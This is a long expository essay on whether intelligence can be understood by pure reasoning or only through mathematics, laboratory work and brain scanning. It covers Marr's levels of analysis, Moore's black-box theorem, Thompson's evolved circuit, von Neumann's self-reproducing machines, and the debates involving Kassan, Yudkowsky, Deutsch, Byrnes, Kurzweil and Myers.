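# Whether intelligence can be understood by reasoning alone, or only with mathematics, laboratory experiments and brain scanning

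## The argument and what it means to understand intelligence

Neuroscientists study intelligence in brains, psychologists in behaviour, and computer scientists in the machines they build. Some researchers in these fields rely on experiments and recordings from living tissue, some on mathematical theory, some on reasoning about what an intelligent system has to do, and some on building systems and seeing what works. The choice of method matters in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because it affects how soon people expect intelligent machines and whose forecasts they trust.

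A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where a pulse in one neuron makes the next more or less likely to send its own. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple units, which loosely imitate neurons. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. Training automatically adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the network does well on examples or at a task. Engineers choose the network's layout and the training procedure but don't write the weights themselves, so they may not understand how a working network does what it does. Interpretability is research that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks.

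### The argument in four steps

One argument about method comes up often in debates about AI. People put it in different words and tend to leave a step out. In full it runs:

1. The human brain is extremely complex.
2. People have tried to reason out how intelligence works, and they have failed.
3. Other sciences of complex things advanced through new instruments and mathematics.
4. So researchers will come to understand intelligence by the same means: heavy mathematics, experiments in the wet lab (a laboratory that works on living tissue, cells or chemicals) and new technology for scanning brains.

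The computer scientist Peter Kassan set out the first two steps at length in a sceptical 2006 essay about AI. Kassan held that the brain has too many parts, too poorly understood, for anyone to model it, and that the pursuit of human-level AI had so far failed. Kassan argued against expecting human-level AI any time soon, by any route, and did not recommend better scanners.

The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar came close to the third step in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, a 2012 response to the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson had written that new tools drive scientific revolutions at least as much as new ideas do. Jogalekar added that the more complex a subject is, the less it lends itself to theory and the more its progress depends on tools. But he also expected the two kinds of revolution to alternate, and suggested that a general theory in biology might borrow from Darwin, who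 drew known facts together into one explanation. His view therefore falls short of the fourth step. Scientific American's *Does Neuroscience need a Newton?* states the conclusion more plainly. It argues that neuroscience does not need one, and that the picture of the brain will come from many thousands of researchers who each settle a small piece of it.

A related complaint recurred in disputes on the internet forum LessWrong from about 2010 to 2015, aimed at researchers who theorised about AI without doing experiments. In a 2015 farewell post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, the organiser of a reading group there objected bluntly to firm conclusions that rested on thought experiments alone. However, the organiser wanted experiments on AI systems rather than on brains.

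Even if all the argument's premises are granted, its conclusion is an uncertain prediction that the study of intelligence will develop as other sciences did. Past failures count against reasoning only if the people who failed were working on the right problem and had a fair chance of solving it. The success of instruments in chemistry is relevant only if intelligence resembles a molecule in the ways that made instruments necessary. The argument also starts with the brain and ends with intelligence, and a person may think the brain is hopelessly intricate without thinking the same of intelligence itself.

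### Mathematics is reasoning too

The argument groups mathematics with laboratory instruments, which is odd because mathematicians can prove theorems by reasoning alone. One reply to *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* illustrated this by asking whether 3,339,799 is prime. Someone with no idea might put the chance at one half. Someone who recalls that 25 of the first 100 numbers are prime, and that primes become rarer as numbers grow, will put it below a quarter without measuring anything. The response was that mathematics is a special case, and that questions about the real world need evidence from outside one's head.

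Whether intelligence can be understood by reasoning alone involves two separate questions. The first is whether the reasoning has to be formal, with exact definitions and proofs, or whether careful argument in ordinary language is enough. The second is whether either kind of reasoning can make progress without new data. Both kinds can be done with or without new data. A neuroscientist can reason informally about a new brain scan, and a theorist can prove theorems from facts known for decades. A LessWrong contributor objected, in response to *preface to a proposal for a new mode of inquiry*, that AI research could not throw out "sophisticated mathematics", but this objection concerned only the first question.

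Pure reasoning here means argument, informal or mathematical, that uses no new experiment or measurement. It includes a proof about what any learning system can do and a philosopher's thought experiment, but not mathematics that extracts a pattern from new recordings. If a theorem explained some important part of intelligence, believers in the four-step argument would be right about mathematics but wrong about the need for new instruments.

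### Four goals under one name

People who talk of understanding intelligence may have any of four goals in mind:

- explaining the human brain, which means showing how these particular cells, with these connections, produce thought and behaviour;
- stating general principles, which would hold for any intelligent system, whatever its material;
- building an intelligent machine;
- predicting what such a machine will do, including in situations where nobody has tried it.

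Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) describes the human brain as one solution to the problem of general intelligence, which evolved under the demands of human environments, and describes much of what the brain does as incidental to the computations it performs. If so, a full explanation of the brain would include much that does not belong in a theory of intelligence, and someone would still have to separate the two. Conversely, a correct general theory might leave open which of many possible designs the human brain uses.

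What the general principles describe depends on how intelligence is defined, and there are competing definitions. According to *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter count a machine as intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings, while François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Neither definition mentions neurons or anything else inside the system. The paper objects that both therefore leave out what kind of internal organisation makes success intelligent rather than accidental. The choice of definition affects the choice of method, because brain measurements offer at most hints to someone who defines intelligence by performance, while someone who defines it by internal organisation has a reason to look inside the system.

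Building differs from the other goals because a person can make something work without understanding how it works. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding not just as competence but as a compact mental model that fits new cases as well as old ones, and so explains why the competence holds up. An engineer who trains a successful network has a competent network but may not have such a model of it. Prediction is also distinct, since someone might forecast a machine's behaviour from a long record of tests without any theory of it, though the forecasts would be least reliable in situations the tests didn't cover.

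There is no neutral standard for when an explanation is good enough. The philosopher Henk de Regt, with Cornelissen and other colleagues (2026), offers one possible standard in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, a comparison of nine disciplines. They hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, contains no contradiction and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible, on their account, if scientists can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A simulation that reproduced a brain cell by cell could run correctly and still fail this test, because its users might have no idea what it would do before they ran it. The test comes from physics and does not fit neuroscience well. De Regt and colleagues repeat an older description of neuroscience as poor in theories and rich in models,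 and they suggest applying the test to models instead.

Researchers who model the brain do not share a goal either. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, listed twelve goals that a model might serve, among them solving practical problems, matching the behaviour of real cells, matching the behaviour of whole animals, and being simple enough to write in a few equations. They then asked 113 researchers to rate 251 of their own papers on each goal, from irrelevant to essential. On average, the researchers rated interpretability (how directly a model relates to something the brain does) highest and medical relevance lowest, though ratings varied widely between papers. This was an informal online survey of people the authors could reach, so the averages deserve little weight. More usefully, Kording and colleagues think that many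 disagreements about a model's merit are really about its purpose, and the same may be true of disagreements about how to understand intelligence. The four-step argument best suits the goal of explaining the human brain, since nobody can deduce the position of a synapse by reasoning alone. Applying it to the other three goals needs a separate defence.

### Marr's three levels

A second distinction concerns the kind of explanation a person wants. In *Vision* (1982), the vision researcher David Marr proposed that understanding a device that processes information requires explaining it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

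At the top is the computational level: what the device does, and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds. Marr derived the reason from what shoppers would accept as a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should leave the price of anything else unchanged. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not matter. Paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together. Buying an item and returning it should cost zero. For prices *a*, *b* and *c*, these rules become:

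- *a* + 0 = *a*
- *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*
- (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*)
- *a* + (−*a*) = 0

These four conditions do not strictly define addition, although Marr called it a theorem that they do. A register that combined two prices by taking the cube root of *a*³ + *b*³ would meet all four, and would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. With one more condition, that a one-penny item always adds a penny to the bill, addition is the only rule that works for prices in whole pennies. The mistake does not undermine Marr's method, but it shows a risk in it. Reasoning from what a system must achieve identifies a single computation only when the list of requirements is complete, and there is no agreed list for intelligence.

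The middle level is representation and algorithm. A representation is a way of writing information down, such as decimal or binary digits. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) defines an algorithm as a set of steps for solving a problem by manipulating data in a particular format. To add 37 and 25 in decimal, the register first adds the right-hand digits, 7 and 5, to get 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, which makes the result 62. In binary, the same sum is 100101 plus 11001, which makes 111110. The numbers are the same in both formats, but the digits and the individual steps differ.

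The lowest level is implementation, the physical parts that carry out the steps. An electronic cash register uses wires and transistors, while an older one uses mechanical parts. A child adding with pencil and paper may follow the same algorithm as either machine. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys (a wooden construction set) that plays noughts and crosses using a standard method that cannot lose.

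The levels depend on one another only loosely. A person can know that a machine adds without knowing whether it uses decimal or binary, and can know its algorithm without knowing what it is made of. A person can therefore predict the total on a cash register without opening it, provided that it adds and works properly. But a machine's physical structure still affects which procedures suit it. Marr pointed out that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as gates, its basic switching elements. Brains are therefore better suited to procedures that do many things at once.

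One of the main points in dispute is how loosely brain tissue is linked to the procedures it carries out. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish physical details that only serve an algorithm, as the chemical treatment of silicon serves any program a chip might run, from details that constrain it, as a small memory prevents a computer from running certain programs. If most details of neurons and synapses only serve the brain's algorithms, a theorist can ignore them and still find out how the brain solves its problems, but if many of them constrain those algorithms, the theorist needs the measurements.

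Marr's scheme has critics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) records earlier proposals to split the middle level in two, and doubts among supporters of neural-network models that every aspect of human behaviour has an explanation at the top level. Neural networks also blur the boundary between the lower two levels, because a trained network's weights are both its procedure and its parts. The levels remain a convenient way to sort claims. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) show this in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* with a program that completes sentences. The claim that it produces grammatical sentences is at the computational level. The claim that it finds the subject, checks whether the subject is singular or plural and then picks the verb to match is about the algorithm. The claim that a certain set of its units encodes singular and plural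 is about implementation. A researcher could establish any one of these claims and be wrong about the other two.

### Three views

The instruments-first view, which is the conclusion of the four-step argument, is that researchers will understand intelligence only through new measurements of brains and the mathematics to analyse them. The reasoning-first view is that people can find the main principles of intelligence by thinking about the problem it solves, using evidence they already have. The building-first view is that the best way to learn about intelligence is to build and test systems that have it. A person may hold different views for different goals. For example, they may expect to need new instruments to explain the human brain, but only tests to predict what a machine will do. Where the views conflict, they differ on whether past attempts to reason out intelligence really failed,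 what a complete connectome explains, how much mathematics has contributed, and what researchers learn from a system when they can measure every part of it.

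## The case that the brain is too complex to reason out

The instruments-first view starts from the size of the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. Kassan estimated that the cortex had 30 billion neurons, roughly twice what later counts found, and about a thousand trillion synapses, a figure he took from the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi. Other synapse estimates are lower, some of them near 150 trillion. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann used a figure of about 10 billion neurons for the whole central nervous system, and by 2006 the usual figure was 100 billion. Researchers could not have settled the number by reasoning and had to count cells.

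Kassan mainly argues that there is no hope of modelling the brain without a detailed chemical model of its synapses, which vary in their speed and in the chemicals they use. A connection in an artificial network is described by one number, its weight. After consulting two specialists, Kassan estimated that describing a real synapse would take between tens of thousands and millions of numbers. At the low end of that estimate, a simulated cortex would need about 10¹⁹ numbers. A computer might have to update all of them a thousand times a second, because a synapse may act more often than that.

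Kassan also argued that a program with one line of code per synapse would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and so would certainly fail. This argument is weaker now, because nobody has to write a trained network's weights line by line. Kassan considered that the program might be simple and the complexity all in the data, but he thought the distinction unimportant.

The claim about synapses is harder to dismiss, though it assumes that their chemistry constrains the brain's algorithms rather than merely implementing them. A defender of the instruments-first view can answer that nobody knows in advance which details to leave out. Kassan gives the example of glial cells, which scientists long thought only supported the brain's neurons, until research reported in 2004 suggested that they might matter nearly as much to thinking. The neuroscientist Andrew Saxe told Nautilus, a science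 magazine, that researchers do not know which level of detail is important and that their intuitions about it vary wildly. Many suspect that a single neuron is complicated enough to count as a network itself. This argument about detail is better than the one from size alone, since critics can reply to the latter that the genome is far too small to list every synapse.

### What tests from outside can settle

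On the instruments-first view, the brain's complexity matters more because its behaviour doesn't reveal its mechanism. A theorist can't work out the mechanism by watching what people do and thinking about what might produce it, because several different theories fit all the available data, a problem called underdetermination.

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore gave this problem an exact form. He imagined a machine in a sealed box, with a finite number of internal states. Someone outside can press buttons and watch the output. Each press moves the machine to a state that depends only on the previous state and the button, and each state has a fixed output. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite set of tests, there is another machine that gives the same results on those tests but different results on some further test. Someone outside who doesn't know a limit on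 the number of internal states therefore can't identify the machine with any finite set of tests.

A small example shows why. Suppose the box has a red button, a blue button and a lamp, which is off at the start.

- Machine A has two states, on and off. Red switches the lamp on and blue switches it off.
- Machine B has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and starts in state 0. The lamp is off in state 0 and on in the others. Blue sends the machine back to state 0. Red moves it up by one, or from state 3 back to state 0.

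| Buttons pressed, from the start | Lamp on machine A | Lamp on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| any sequence ending in blue | off | off |
| red | on | on |
| red, red | on | on |
| red, red, red | on | on |
| red, red, red, red | on | off |

The machines agree on all 14 possible tests of one, two or three presses, and differ on only one of the 16 tests with four presses. A tester who tried all 16 would still miss a version of machine B with five states. With 40 states, the first difference would appear at the fortieth press, in one sequence out of about 1.1 trillion.

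However, if the tester knows that the machine has at most *n* states (where *n* is at least 2) and can reset it before each test, trying every sequence of 2*n* − 2 presses is enough to predict its behaviour from then on. Four states require 64 sequences of six presses, and 40 states require about 3 × 10²³ sequences of 78 presses. A brain has so many possible states that knowing such a limit is no practical help. The range of inputs is just as unmanageable. Kassan calculated that if each of the roughly 127 million light receptors in one eye could only be on or off, the number of possible patterns would have more than 38 million digits.

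Even a complete record of behaviour would not show what mechanism produced it. Two machines can give the same results on every possible test and still work differently inside, as a decimal cash register and a binary one do. Introspection does not solve the problem, because a person's account of how they think is also behaviour produced by the brain. The account may also be inaccurate. Kassan cites studies in which people at the highest level of expertise did not notice that they were making decisions. Programmers who interviewed experts and wrote down their rules therefore produced what he calls "beginner systems".

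The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch made a similar complaint in the discussion after von Neumann's lecture. He said that people who build computers have a blueprint, whereas biologists face "an alien, or enemy's, machine". McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had already proved that a network of simplified neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not which network the brain uses. McCulloch said researchers need the wiring diagram to find that out.

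Von Neumann thought that a network designed from a description of behaviour would probably be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. The task was to find a network that would fit in the skull, run on the body's energy and grow under genetic control. These requirements rule out many networks that behave correctly, and people know them only from measuring brains and bodies.

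However, Moore's theorem rules out only certainty, which scientists rarely have anyway. After 14 identical results, most people would guess machine A because it is simpler, and the theorem doesn't make that a bad guess. Opening the box helps, because it limits how many states the machine can have and so how many explanations remain. But it doesn't end the problem, because the neurons and synapses inside are sealed boxes too, and a researcher still has to know what to look for. McCulloch said that biologists needed "some theory to start from", even a wrong one, so that they could ask a question an experiment might answer. He had taught the anatomy of the nervous system for years before theory gave him a reason to ask anatomists for precise details.

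### Designs that nobody would have drawn

Evolution gives supporters of the instruments-first view another reason to distrust reasoning. Reasoning about a mechanism usually means asking how a sensible designer would have made it, but natural selection keeps whatever works, including arrangements no designer would consider. An experiment by the computer scientist Adrian Thompson, reported in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), shows how strange the results can be.

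Thompson used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of 100 cells in one corner. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacted in less than five billionths of a second, about 20,000 times shorter than one cycle of the higher tone, and many people thought the task impossible.

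The procedure imitated natural selection:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings and loaded each in turn onto the real chip.
2. It played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how far its average output differed between the tones.
3. It kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others, favouring parents with high scores. It often combined parts of two parents, and it changed an average of 2.7 bits at random in each new string.
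4. It repeated the process with the new set of 50.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts whatever it received. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. The full run of about 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

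To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Someone working from the wiring diagram would have dismissed these cells as irrelevant. Later analysis still did not find the physical effect that let the circuit measure time.

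Thompson's explanation is that human designers have to keep their work manageable, so they divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and treat each group of parts as a single unit. Without those restrictions, they would have to track the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution doesn't need them because it only tests whether the whole circuit works. If brains evolved in the same way, a theorist who assumes they have tidy parts with separate jobs may be wrong.

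But the circuit was also delicate. It worked across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population of circuits to another part of the same chip, the score of the circuit that had performed best fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

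A brain could not depend so closely on the quirks of its parts. Each one grows afresh, from cells that differ from those of its parents, and has to keep working through injury and illness. Von Neumann observed that organisms seem built to make the effects of faults as small as possible. In the discussion of his lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss pointed out that a nervous system can do essentially the same thing after unpredictable changes to its pathways. Selection in varied conditions should remove designs that work with only one set of cells. Thompson proposed to use this effect by testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures. Brains may still exploit physical effects that are common to all neurons and that no theorist has thought of, so his experiment remains a fair warning about mechanisms. The warning does not extend to what a circuit computes, because Thompson knew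 exactly what his computed, since he had set the task, and any engineer could design another circuit to do the same job.

### What biology needed instruments for

In biology, instruments have famously revealed facts that reasoning alone had not. Nobody deduced that living things consist of cells. Robert Hooke saw cell walls in cork through a microscope in the 1660s, but biologists did not conclude that all plants and animals are made of cells until the 1830s, after many more observations. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix of DNA in 1953 by building models that fitted known chemistry, but they relied on measurements from X-ray images made in Rosalind Franklin's laboratory.

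The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain tissue with electron microscopes, wants his field to describe the brain before trying to explain it. In a 2020 interview with Nautilus, he compared his work to the Hubble telescope and genome sequencing, which give people something to theorise about by describing what is there. He said biologists are too easily seduced by ideas they like, and that to relate neurons to behaviour, "you gotta have the wiring diagram". According to the magazine, a diagram of a single mouse brain would take up two billion gigabytes, more than 20,000 times as much data as all the books ever written.

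But when Lichtman was asked whether a complete diagram would allow people to understand the brain as a whole, he said no. He compared the brain to New York City, where too much happens at once for anyone to claim to understand it. His position supports the claim that measurements are necessary, but it also gives reason to doubt that they will be enough.

The history of biology also includes a case that favors reasoning. In the same 1948 lecture, five years before the discovery of the double helix, von Neumann worked out by reasoning how a machine could reproduce itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, the early theory was almost entirely his work.

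He began with a puzzle. A machine that builds another machine seemingly must contain a full description of it and the equipment to read and follow that description. The builder should therefore be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation simpler than the last. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and some have become more complicated over long periods of evolution.

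Von Neumann's solution has three parts, which sit in a reservoir of loose components:

- A is a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it.
- B is a copier, which can duplicate any description.
- C is a controller, which has A build the new machine, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

The three together form a machine, D, which cannot reproduce on its own because it has nothing to read. Once a description of D is inserted, A reads it and builds a new D, B copies the description, and C inserts the copy into the new D. The result is identical to the original, including the description.

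The machine has to use the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. If it only followed the instructions, its offspring would have no description and could not reproduce. Because the machine copies the description without interpreting it, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need another inside it, and so on without end. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* adds that there are simpler ways to make something that merely replicates, but that von Neumann wanted the logical requirements for machines that could evolve. His scheme allows evolution because the description can cover both D and an additional machine, F. A random change to the part about D will usually be fatal, but a change to the part about F gives offspring that still reproduce, make something different and pass the change on.

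Living cells turned out to have the arrangement von Neumann had worked out by reasoning, in which a stored description is used in two separate ways. The cell reads the instructions in its DNA to make proteins, and other machinery copies them without interpreting them. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene and his copier to the duplication of genetic material.

Von Neumann's argument doesn't show that the description is made of DNA, how a molecule gets copied or which chemical sequence stands for which part of a protein. He deliberately set such questions aside and treated the elementary components as black boxes with known behaviour. He estimated that about a dozen kinds would be enough, and warned that his method was a poor way to check whether such assumptions were true. The double helix suggested how copying works, since each strand can act as a template for the other, and biochemists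 deciphered the code by experiment in the 1960s. Von Neumann also suspected that real genes hold general cues rather than a complete description of the organism, but he didn't try to work out how that could be enough.

His success is evidence that reasoning can find a principle before anyone has seen the mechanism. But he already knew that organisms have genes and reproduce without loss, and he had Alan Turing's proof that one computing machine can imitate any other if it has a description of it. Self-reproduction, unlike intelligence, is also a goal that can be stated exactly in a sentence.

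Von Neumann doubted that the brain's workings could be described simply. His example was seeing that two shapes are alike. It is easy to define a triangle with straight sides, but harder to cover triangles with curved sides, unfinished sides or no outline at all, only shading, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise. A full definition of visual likeness might fill thousands of volumes, or be more than anyone could write. He suggested that the simplest description of it might be the connections of the visual brain themselves. If so, no amount of thought would produce a shorter theory, and researchers would have to examine the connections.

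He offered this only as a possibility, and still believed that understanding the brain would require a new, essentially logical theory. Artificial networks have since supported part of his suspicion. They recognise objects using huge numbers of weights, and nobody has reduced what they do to a short definition. But their designers did not need a map of the visual brain to build them. Lichtman's team uses such networks, whose layout resembles the cortex only crudely, to trace neurons in its microscope images.

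## The case that intelligence can be worked out by reasoning

Supporters of the reasoning-first view deny that a theory of intelligence has to start from the brain's wiring, so they can accept that nobody will ever deduce that wiring by thinking about it. They have four main arguments, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

### A missing idea

The first argument is that researchers lack an idea, not data. Its best-known statement is *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the theory of safe AI. The parable is about people who add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their calculators use a huge table of sums, typed in by experts, that only covers numbers from zero to a hundred, so entering 200 plus 200 gives an error message. The experts think general addition is at least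 a century away, and they disagree about how to get there. Some want to store more sums, and some want a machine that learns by watching apples or reading the web. Others would imitate evolution, wait for computers as powerful as a brain, scan every neuron of a person who can add, or train a neural network without understanding how it works.

These proposals include both the instruments-first view and the building-first view. Yudkowsky complains that the experts all try to work around their ignorance of what addition is instead of removing it. Someone who understood addition could write a short program that adds column by column, carries where necessary and works for numbers of any length. Until someone understands it, he argues, clever schemes will keep failing, and their inventors won't foresee the failures because they lack the insight needed to spot the problem.

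Yudkowsky's real example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. People who hear a burglar alarm suspect a burglar, but change their minds if they learn there has just been a small earthquake. Standard logic can't express this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. Researchers had devised dozens of special logics to get around the problem, but Pearl's networks of probabilities solve it directly. Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm, which never rings otherwise. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 50%. An earthquake would fully explain the alarm, so news of one brings the chance back down to 0.1%. This can be derived without a brain scan, and it holds for any reasoner, whatever it is made of.

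The physicist David Deutsch thinks the idea missing from artificial intelligence research is philosophical. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argued that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence is possible. According to Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he also saw virtually no progress towards it in six decades of research. His reason was that people create new explanations, and nobody can specify this ability the way programmers specify other features of a program. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper. The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) attributes to him the view that scientific theories are bold conjectures, which evidence can test but can't supply. He therefore denies that minds learn by extrapolating from experience. Someone who had only seen dates beginning with 19, and who relied on extrapolation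 alone, would have expected another on 1 January 2000. People expected a 20 because they could explain how the calendar works.

In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, several contributors replied that this argument works only against a crude kind of extrapolation. A learner that had also seen 10 follow 9 and 100 follow 99 could predict from experience that 2000 would follow 1999. One contributor concluded that the remaining work was engineering, mainly better methods of learning and search. Another answered that calling creativity a search is correct but doesn't explain it, just as calling dark matter a matter of physics doesn't explain dark matter.

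A more basic objection is that there may not be a single missing idea. Addition is one operation with a short definition, but intelligence may be a collection of abilities that require many modest ideas, or a few ideas and an enormous amount of training. Pearl's success shows that researchers sometimes lack an insight into one kind of reasoning, but not that a single insight would explain the rest of intelligence.

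The parable is also less convincing now, because one of the proposals Yudkowsky mocked is close to how large language models learn, as *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) points out. These models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The essay traces the mistake to the analogy between addition and intelligence. Language is more complicated than addition, so nobody should learn to add by way of language. But language is only a part of intelligence, and people have written down much of what they know, so it may be a good way to reach intelligence.

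Yudkowsky could reply that nobody fully understands how these networks work, so the insight is still missing. That is a fair answer if the goal is to state general principles, but a poor one if the goal is to build an intelligent machine, because he had said that schemes for bypassing the insight never work.

### Simple functions, tangled mechanisms

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does not think the difficulty of explaining brains in full makes it hard to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he accepts much of what the instruments-first view claims about brains. He expects neurons to exploit physical side effects, as Thompson's evolved chip did, and he doubts that anyone will explain every detail of even the simplest worm's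 nervous system in the foreseeable future.

Byrnes's best example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms in the digestive system of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have its wiring diagram, but after decades of recordings and computer modelling they still can't fully explain how it works, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and its composition changes over time. Yet Byrnes says he could do the circuit's job, producing a rhythm, in one line of code.

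He generalises from this that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why it helps, and can write ordinary code that does the same. He argues that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so those regularities should explain whatever a circuit contributes, however strange its mechanism. In Marr's terms, the computational level can be simple even when the implementation is very complicated.

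This suggests an answer to Kassan's point about glial cells. Byrnes, who says he knows almost nothing about them, expects that a brain would lose many of its abilities without them, because evolution uses whatever is available. But he thinks that if glial cells had never existed, evolution would have produced a circuit that did the same job, and it might not even have looked very different.

Byrnes also concludes that the main principles of human intelligence should be easier to find than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident, or might help it survive something that happens once in five generations, and nobody knows how to tell which. With human intelligence, people can list the abilities they want to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing a technology. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a few chosen human abilities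 against everything the worm's nervous system does, though Byrnes later added a note saying he meant to make that contrast.

The rhythm is a convenient example because everyone knows what a rhythm is. If nobody knows what a circuit is for, someone has to find out before writing the code, perhaps by recording from the circuit or seeing what goes wrong without it. A circuit's job may also have no short description, as von Neumann suspected of the ability to see that two shapes are alike. Byrnes allows for something like this in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks control instincts. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others could survive without any simple reason behind it.

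Byrnes is more confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. He describes it as a fairly uniform system that learns patterns, makes predictions and chooses actions that bring rewards. If that is right, anything useful the neocortex does must improve its predictions or choices, and people should be able to say how. But this description comes partly from neuroscience, and many neuroscientists would dispute it. He also thinks the most promising researchers combine knowledge of useful algorithms with findings from neuroscience and psychology. His argument therefore supports reasoning from existing measurements rather than ignoring the brain.

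Byrnes believes that researchers already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence, though he calls this a gut feeling without much justification. He acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries, but he suspects they mean the larger task of explaining every calculation in the brain and how its cells carry it out. He agrees that this task will take that long.

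### What the size of the genome implies

The human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds. Picking one of four takes two bits, so the whole sequence amounts to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes. Recording where one synapse leads means picking one of 86 billion neurons, which takes 37 bits. Even at a low estimate of 150 trillion synapses, a list of the connections would fill about 700 trillion bytes, some 900,000 times as much as the genome. Brains must therefore grow by rules that apply repeatedly, with chance and experience settling the details, and a theorist might hope to discover those rules.

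The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that a short set of instructions can produce the brain's complexity. Kurzweil (2006) compared the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture that comes from repeatedly applying one short formula (square a number and add a constant) to its own result. He said that a few thousand bytes of the genome describe the wiring of the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement that has more than half of the brain's neurons. These bytes, he said, specify an arrangement of four types of neuron, which the growing brain repeats ten billion times with some random variation. In 2010 he estimated that the genome would shrink to 50 million bytes without its redundancies. He attributed 25 million of those bytes to the brain's design, equivalent to about a million lines of code.

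The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), answered that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and conditions for using them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, he wrote, so the genome is the data and the growth of the organism is the program. His example was RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long that plays a part in the brain. Biologists had to discover its function by altering one protein at a time and measuring what happened to others, rather than deducing it from its sequence.

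Myers also observed that nobody could yet predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence. The AI program AlphaFold can now do this for most proteins, but it learned to do so from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, only to show that its design was simpler than people thought. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers rejected that argument too. He argued that when a process takes in more information as it goes along, the amount it starts with doesn't limit the complexity of the result. The number of transistors in an Intel chip, for example, doesn't show that operating systems and computer games are simple. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), mostly sided with Myers, pointing out that a brain interacts with its environment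 from the beginning. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, for example, and the language areas need exposure to language.

Myers and Novella are right about an adult brain, which contains a lifetime of learning. But Kurzweil was talking about the design that does the learning, and the environment probably adds less to that design than you would expect from the comparison with software. Children learn to see, walk and talk almost everywhere, so the design can't depend on many facts about any particular place.

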